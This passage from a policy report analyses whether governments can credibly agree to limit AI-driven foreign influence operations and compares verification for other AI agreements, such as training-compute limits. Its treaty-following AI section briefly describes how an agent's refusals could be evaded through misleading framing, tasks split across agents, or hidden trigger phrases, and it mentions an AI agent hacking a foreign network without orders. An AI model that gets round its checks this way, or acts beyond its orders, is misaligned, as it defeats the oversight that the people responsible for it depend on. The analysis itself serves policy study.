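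Sceptics can object that the United States would give up a bargaining chip before Russia or China had offered anything. Neither country could verify US compliance, and a president could rescind the order, perhaps secretly. Knake replies that the chip is worth little, since open support fits democratic principles better and, on Levin's averages, works better. A spending law would also be harder to undo than an order.

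Knake cites the 2015 hacking agreement as proof that going first can work, because the United States had already publicly renounced commercial espionage. But China was also facing criminal charges and the threat of sanctions, so the precedent is weak. The coalition is the more promising part of the plan. In the earlier example of public pledges, deterring a campaign worth 2 with a 20% chance of discovery required a penalty of 10. Ten members that could each impose a penalty of 1 would be enough, but only if all of them acted.

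### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies already restrict influence operations without any agreement between governments. OpenAI and Anthropic close the accounts of operators they discover, and they can continue even if nobody reciprocates.

A government that loses its account with an AI company can switch to an open-weight model, but a harder problem is that companies answer to their own governments. MacCarthy and Schonander report that in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign access to the model and Anthropic withdrew it from public use. Washington later lifted the restriction on that model. The order did not concern propaganda, but it gives Beijing reason to doubt that an American company would refuse a secret request from the CIA. Washington is unlikely to see Chinese companies as more independent.

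Voluntary agreements between companies would not remove this doubt. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a "moral" agreement to police themselves after a White House meeting, according to Euronews' *Крупнейшие ИИ-компании подписали «моральное» соглашение о самоконтроле после встречи в Белом доме* (2026).

Companies sometimes act against influence operations by their own government or its partners, as Meta did with the American military's fake accounts and Anthropic did with the campaign by the United Arab Emirates. A company could make its neutrality easier to believe by applying one published rule to every government, including its own, and letting outside auditors examine how it enforced the rule. The auditors would also need access to any separate models the company supplied to intelligence agencies, and those agencies would resist this.

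### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty commitments into AI agents. Such an agent would refuse instructions that would violate a particular treaty and otherwise do what its user asks. AI companies already use a related method when they train models to follow a written "constitution". Scale AI, an American company, markets a model called Defense Llama whose training data include the laws of war.

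A government cannot easily prove what it will order its staff to do next year, but it might be able to show that its AI systems would refuse certain orders. For example, if a treaty forbade undisclosed state accounts and a ministry told its AI agent to open 500 accounts posing as Ecuadorian teachers, the agent would compare the order with the treaty and decline.

The agent would need clear rules and honest information. The article considers having agents apply the ordinary legal rules for interpreting treaties, or giving a treaty its own rules and tribunal. Neither would help much if the text merely banned "interference", because the agent would face the same dispute over the word's meaning that lawyers do. A contractor could also mislead the agent by describing the teachers as characters in a language course, or have one agent write the posts and another create the accounts, so that neither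 saw the whole plan.

The most serious objection is that a government could show its rival a treaty-following agent and run its influence campaigns on another model. The article covers only agents that states deploy, but governments often hire private firms for this work.

It is also unclear who would do the checking. A rival would not trust a developer from the same country as the government using the agent, so the rival's own inspectors or an international body would need to test the model and confirm that the ministry was running the same version. They would also have to look for hidden phrases that switched off the refusals, and repeat the checks after every update. This would require access to an intelligence service's computers, which Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests governments would refuse. Scher and Thiergart assume that a country might spend billions of dollars to defeat checks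 on AI development, but evading this check would take only an open-weight model and a few chips.

The agents could still stop some breaches. If an ambitious official acting without orders tried to use the ministry's approved system, it would refuse and could record the attempt. That would help a government control its own staff, but it would do little about violations ordered from the top. For example, ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the campaign went ahead anyway.

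### Ranking the options

The ranking below is this report's own assessment, based on the four tests. It orders the options by how likely they are to hold between rivals, regardless of their effect on influence operations.

| Rank | Option | Clear line? | Breach visible? | Both sides gain? | Survives some cheating? | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel for questions | Yes | Silence is visible, lies are not | Yes | Yes | States, in 1988 |
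| 2 | No tampering with votes | Yes | Usually | Unequally, but at low cost | Yes, with paper ballots | States |
| 3 | No faking of leaders | Mostly | The fake is, its maker may not be | Yes | Only if officials can confirm messages | Analysts |
| 4 | Knake's ban and coalition | Only with a definition | Mainly to Congress | Mostly democracies | Partly | An analyst |
| 5 | Limits set by AI companies | Each company decides | On its own models | Unequally | Yes | Companies |
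| 6 | Disclosure of state-run AI accounts | Yes | Seldom | Unequally | Poorly | Analysts |
| 7 | Treaty-following AI | Depends on the treaty | Seldom | Unclear | Poorly | Analysts |
| – | General ban | No | Seldom | Unequally | No | – |

The channel ranks first because it requires almost no trust. A government that lied through it would leave its rival only slightly worse off. The ban on vote tampering ranks above the ban on faking leaders because hacking election systems usually leaves more evidence, and a recount can repair the damage. A convincing fake during a nuclear alert might do harm before anyone could correct it.

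Knake's plan would rank higher if Congress wrote the definition, and below the company limits if it remained an order without one. The company limits rank in the middle because they restrain a company's foreign customers better than they restrain its own government. Disclosure ranks above treaty-following AI because platforms and journalists can look for unlabelled accounts without access to an intelligence service's computers.

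The options would rank very differently if the measure were how much covert influence each would stop if everyone complied. Disclosure would be near the top because it would forbid many of the fake accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have traced to governments, while the three leading options would forbid almost none of them. Those three would still strengthen one another. For instance, if a recording of a rival's commander ordering an attack appeared during a crisis, the channel would let officials ask within minutes whether it was genuine.

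## What the answer implies for agreements on other AI capabilities

A general ban on influence operations fails because governments disagree about what it should prohibit, rivals miss most breaches, and an operation needs too little equipment for others to count. These problems don't come from AI itself. Other uses of AI differ on each point, so some agreements about them may be easier to keep.

### Influence operations and four other subjects

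The table compares influence operations with four other areas where governments or analysts have proposed restraint. The first three features determine how reliably a rival can tell whether a government is cheating. A shared danger increases what both sides lose if the deal collapses (R − P in the repeated game), and the last column shows the gain from cheating (T − R).

| Subject | Clear line? | Visible breach? | Few suppliers or countable inputs? | Shared danger? | Gain from cheating |
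|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence operations | No | Seldom | No, a few chips are enough | Weak | Usually small, but so is the cost |
| Human control over nuclear and other major military decisions | Clear for nuclear launch, vague for "major" operations | Almost never | No | Very strong for nuclear launch | Small for nuclear launch, larger in conventional war |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | Rarely | Weapons partly, software no | Moderate | Large in wartime |
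| Offensive cyber operations | Depends on the target and the motive | The damage often, the culprit less often | No | Moderate | Large |
| Training of very capable models | Yes, if the limit is a number | For large runs | Yes, for now | Strong, if both governments believe in it | Possibly decisive |

Outsiders can hardly ever see whether a state keeps a human in charge of its nuclear weapons, but few leaders want to hand that control to a machine. Limits on training large models would be easier to check because outsiders could count the chips, but a government that secretly trained a far better model than its rival's might gain more than it would lose if caught.

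### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have reached three understandings on AI since 2024, two of them about military decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the statement in its summary of the meeting, but the two leaders signed nothing and arranged no way to check compliance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written as the two governments prepared new talks in 2026, calls the Lima statement their only concrete understanding on AI up to then.

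Officials had also met in Geneva that May for the first intergovernmental talks on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as another way to steady the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, after two years without official talks on AI between their governments.

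The second understanding came out of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government wrote its own version. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", and adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), contains the same dialogue and channel. It also reports that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Neither version provides for any checking, and the American one does not define an incident.

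The dialogue is the nearest thing the two governments have to a channel for questions, which ranked first among the narrower agreements. Because nobody has defined an incident, the dialogue could cover influence operations. An American official could ask about a network of fake personas, and a Chinese official could complain about an American-funded news site. Before the summit, however, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, so it may have narrower uses in mind. It has also limited what the dialogue can become. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that talks must not "drift toward global governance".

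The third understanding is the broadest and the least documented. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview, in which Bessent described the commitment in three ways:

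- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Under the first promise, a human would have to take part when AI picks a single target, while under the third, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave AI to choose every target for the rest of the day.

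The Chinese account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying more loosely that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", and does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that the leaders set out contrasting approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

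The leaders could put the wording in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. On 5 December, RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump said Xi would attend. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Tariffs are likely to take up much of the meeting, since the planned cuts and the future of the tariff truce are both undecided.

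### Why the nuclear promise needs no inspectors

The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons is easier to believe than Russia's offers of non-interference, even though both look like cheap talk, because a government would gain less by breaking it. Suppose a government would gain 0.1 (T − R) by letting a machine decide on nuclear use, and would lose 5 (R − P) in each later period if mutual restraint collapsed. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a chance of discovery of about 0.2% is enough to deter it. If the government sees no gain at all, its promise is believable even with no chance of discovery.

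Some governments may see a gain in taking humans out of nuclear launch decisions. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could order a retaliatory strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts a duty crew still had to take the last step. A government that feared such an attack might be tempted to remove the crew, and its rivals would probably never know. They would have to judge any promise to keep the crew by how secure they thought that government's leaders felt.

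A promise changes little if governments would have behaved the same way without it. It can still help an official who wants to stop a colleague from automating another step, and it gives the two sides agreed wording to build on.

The same reasoning works less well for the rest of what Bessent described. In a conventional war, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, so cheating brings a real advantage that grows during the fighting. The promise is therefore weakest in the areas that the Shenzhen understanding adds to the Lima one.

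### Autonomous weapons and cyber operations

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. An agreement restricting such weapons would be hard to verify because a drone that needs approval and one that doesn't can be the same machine running different software, which its owner could change after an inspection. Observing the drones in combat would not settle the question either. If a drone kept attacking after jamming cut its radio link, it might have chosen its own target, or an operator might have picked the target before the link was cut.

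Inspectors would therefore need to examine the software inside working weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check compliance with AI agreements, found that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons face "severe political challenges". The same dilemma blocks inspections of influence work. Governments can still publish their own rules, as the Pentagon did in 2012 when it required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But a published rule shows only what a government has told its soldiers in peacetime.

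Of the other uses of AI, offensive cyber operations most closely resemble influence operations. Both are secret and well suited to proxies, and operators can run open-weight models for either. Hacking is somewhat easier to restrain because break-ins leave logs, which helped outsiders count them after the 2015 agreement on commercial espionage. Negotiators can also define a forbidden target, such as a power grid or a hospital, more easily than a forbidden message.

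Even when the target is clear, a spy who maps a power company's network takes many of the same steps as a saboteur preparing to shut off the power, and governments have never agreed to give up spying. States can also gain more from cheating here than from most influence operations, because a foothold in a rival's network is useful in any future crisis. In the same interview, Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead.

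AI adds one danger that both governments share. An AI agent can break into a foreign network without orders, and the victim may mistake the intrusion for a state attack. A government whose agent did this would want to explain quickly, and giving such explanations is probably the best use of the new incident channel. A government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation, but asking would not leave its rival worse off.

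### How states could check limits on training

An agreement could set a numerical limit on training. Large runs need so many chips that inspectors could look for the equipment needed to exceed the limit.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It sets two thresholds, which measure the total calculations used to train a model:

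- Below 10²² operations, developers could train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

The draft's upper limit is low enough that it would forbid anyone from training a new model on the scale of two that people can already download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

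To check the draft's limits, governments would first find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. They would then follow every new chip from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make the best ones. Finally, they would monitor how the chips were used. The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

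The third task has to overcome the same fear of inspectors that prevents checks on influence work, because data centres hold trade secrets and perhaps military secrets. Harack and colleagues think such checks could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would install simple devices in each data centre solely for verification. It would also use a separate data centre, which both sides have checked and trust, to run computations without revealing private data.

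The devices could record short fingerprints of the data passing between chips, and the owner would declare which programs it ran. The trusted data centre would then rerun a random sample of that work and compare the fingerprints. Inspectors would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the model. If the owner had misdescribed 5% of the work, checking 100 random samples would detect this with a probability of 99.4%, because the chance of missing it every time is only 0.95¹⁰⁰. If the owner had misdescribed 1%, the probability would be 63%. Influence operations can't be checked as reliably because there is no complete record to sample.

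This covers only the chips that inspectors know about. The next table shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish a run in 90 days, if each chip achieved 40% of its maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Size of training run (operations) | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | About 320 |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | About 32,000 |

Satellites reliably find only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, so they would miss a secret training run far above the draft treaty's upper limit. Sixteen chips would reach 10²² operations in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ at the same speed. A cheater would get there faster by linking twenty groups of sixteen chips in different buildings, although slow connections between the groups would waste much of their computing power. The treaty therefore depends on counting chips, but hundreds of thousands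 of leading AI chips have no publicly known owner. Governments with legal powers would find many more of these chips than outside researchers have.

American policy may make chips harder to count. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, monitors would have to track production inside Chinese factories, because exporters in other countries would no longer have the records. MacCarthy and Schonander list export controls among the questions the new dialogue has to settle.

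### When computing power stops tracking capability

A training limit measured in operations becomes looser as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data quickly increase what a model can do for a given amount of computing. By the time their proposed treaty took effect, a model trained at its upper limit would probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount of computing today, and perhaps much more capable.

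Better training methods can make an agreement much harder to verify. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 32,000 H100s 90 days to train today would take about 10,700 H100s for the same time next year, roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find, and about 3,600 the year after. Satellites could then easily miss a breach that they would have found when the treaty began.

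The draft treaty allows for this problem by letting members change the thresholds and by restricting both training and research into better algorithms. But a ban on research has many of the weaknesses of a ban on influence operations. A few people in an ordinary office may be able to develop a useful idea about training, and the same work can have innocent purposes. The draft would rely partly on whistleblowers to report banned research, and a small team has few people who could come forward.

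Better training methods weaken thresholds for single training runs more than they weaken a cap on a country's total chips, because researchers need chips to test new ideas, many of which fail. A country with few chips would probably find better methods more slowly, so the cap could restrain it even if no single run broke a rule.

The temptation to cheat is the harder obstacle. If a secret model gave a government a lasting advantage worth 20, and the government lost 2 in each later period once the deal ended, its total future loss would be only 18 at a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Even certain discovery after the fact would not deter it from cheating. If both governments instead believed that an open race might end in catastrophe, and put the loss at 6 in each period, the total would be 54, and about a 37% chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating. Discovery during the training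 run would help further, because the other side could respond before the cheater had a usable model.

Whether such a treaty could hold therefore depends mostly on what leaders believe about the danger. Scher and colleagues, who think a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, concede the political will does not yet exist. They also accept that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. The Trump administration wants to keep that lead and evidently weighs the risks differently.

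### Does failure on influence predict failure elsewhere?

Even if states cannot keep a promise about fake accounts, they would not necessarily break one about weapons or superintelligence. In arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles but not their anti-satellite weapons. They distrusted each other in both cases, so the difference came largely from the technologies.

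If states cannot credibly commit to not using AI for foreign influence, they will probably also struggle to make credible agreements about other government uses of finished models. A ministry can run such a model on a few chips, and its use for hacking or propaganda can look ordinary from outside. Agreements about producing new models are easier to verify as long as production needs thousands of chips. Better algorithms are reducing that number, though from a very high starting point.

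The prediction also fails where states do not much want to cheat, as with an agreement not to let machines decide on nuclear war. Such an agreement does not depend on verification, so it can work even if it is hard to verify.

Successfully restricting AI training would do little to curb foreign influence. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to preserve access to current AI, which already writes propaganda well, so Storm-1516 could keep smearing candidates even under a perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence.

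### Do broken promises on influence spoil other deals?

A second worry is that if a government is caught breaking a promise about influence, other governments will not believe its promises about anything else. In that case, a weak agreement on influence could do more harm than no agreement.

At the Washington summit in December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of nuclear missiles. Gorbachev also made his promise about disinformation at that summit, and the KGB was still breaking it the following April. The Senate nevertheless approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. The treaty let each side inspect the other's missile sites, so senators did not have to rely on Gorbachev's word.

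Similarly, in February 2021 the United States and Russia extended the New START treaty for five years, although American officials had accused Russia of interfering in the 2016 and 2020 U.S. elections.

How much a breach should lower trust depends on how common such breaches are. Suppose that American officials think there is a 50% chance that a rival is reliable, meaning that it generally keeps its promises under temptation. They expect a reliable government to break a promise about influence 30% of the time, perhaps through a careless contractor, and an unreliable one 90% of the time. After a breach, the chance that the rival is reliable falls to 25%:

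(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

But if they expect even reliable governments to break such promises 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to 47%. The 80% assumption seems closer to the truth, since France and the United States have both run covert campaigns after joining the Paris Call.

Breaking a pledge not to use AI for foreign influence would do the most damage to other promises that nobody can check, such as the Shenzhen understanding as it applies to conventional war. It would damage a training limit much less, because other states could check whether the fingerprints from a data centre matched without having to trust the government that owned it.

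Breaches can also damage other agreements through domestic politics. A president who proposed a treaty with Beijing a week after voters had learned of a Chinese smear campaign would struggle to get it through the Senate, however good its inspections were. Governments can also deliberately extend a dispute from one subject to another, as Russia did when it suspended New START over Western support for Ukraine.

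Both governments seem to want to keep the issues between them separate. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the Shenzhen understanding. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The summits have so far produced modest results, but CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that analysts valued the September agreements because they set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

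Keeping the subjects apart leaves a government with less to threaten. But a small threat that is easy to lift, like the one over AIDS research in 1987, is safer than a large one. A government that left the incident channel in response to a fake video would lose a way to ask about the next one. Suspending a visit or a joint research project would do it less harm and be easier to reverse once the campaign stopped.
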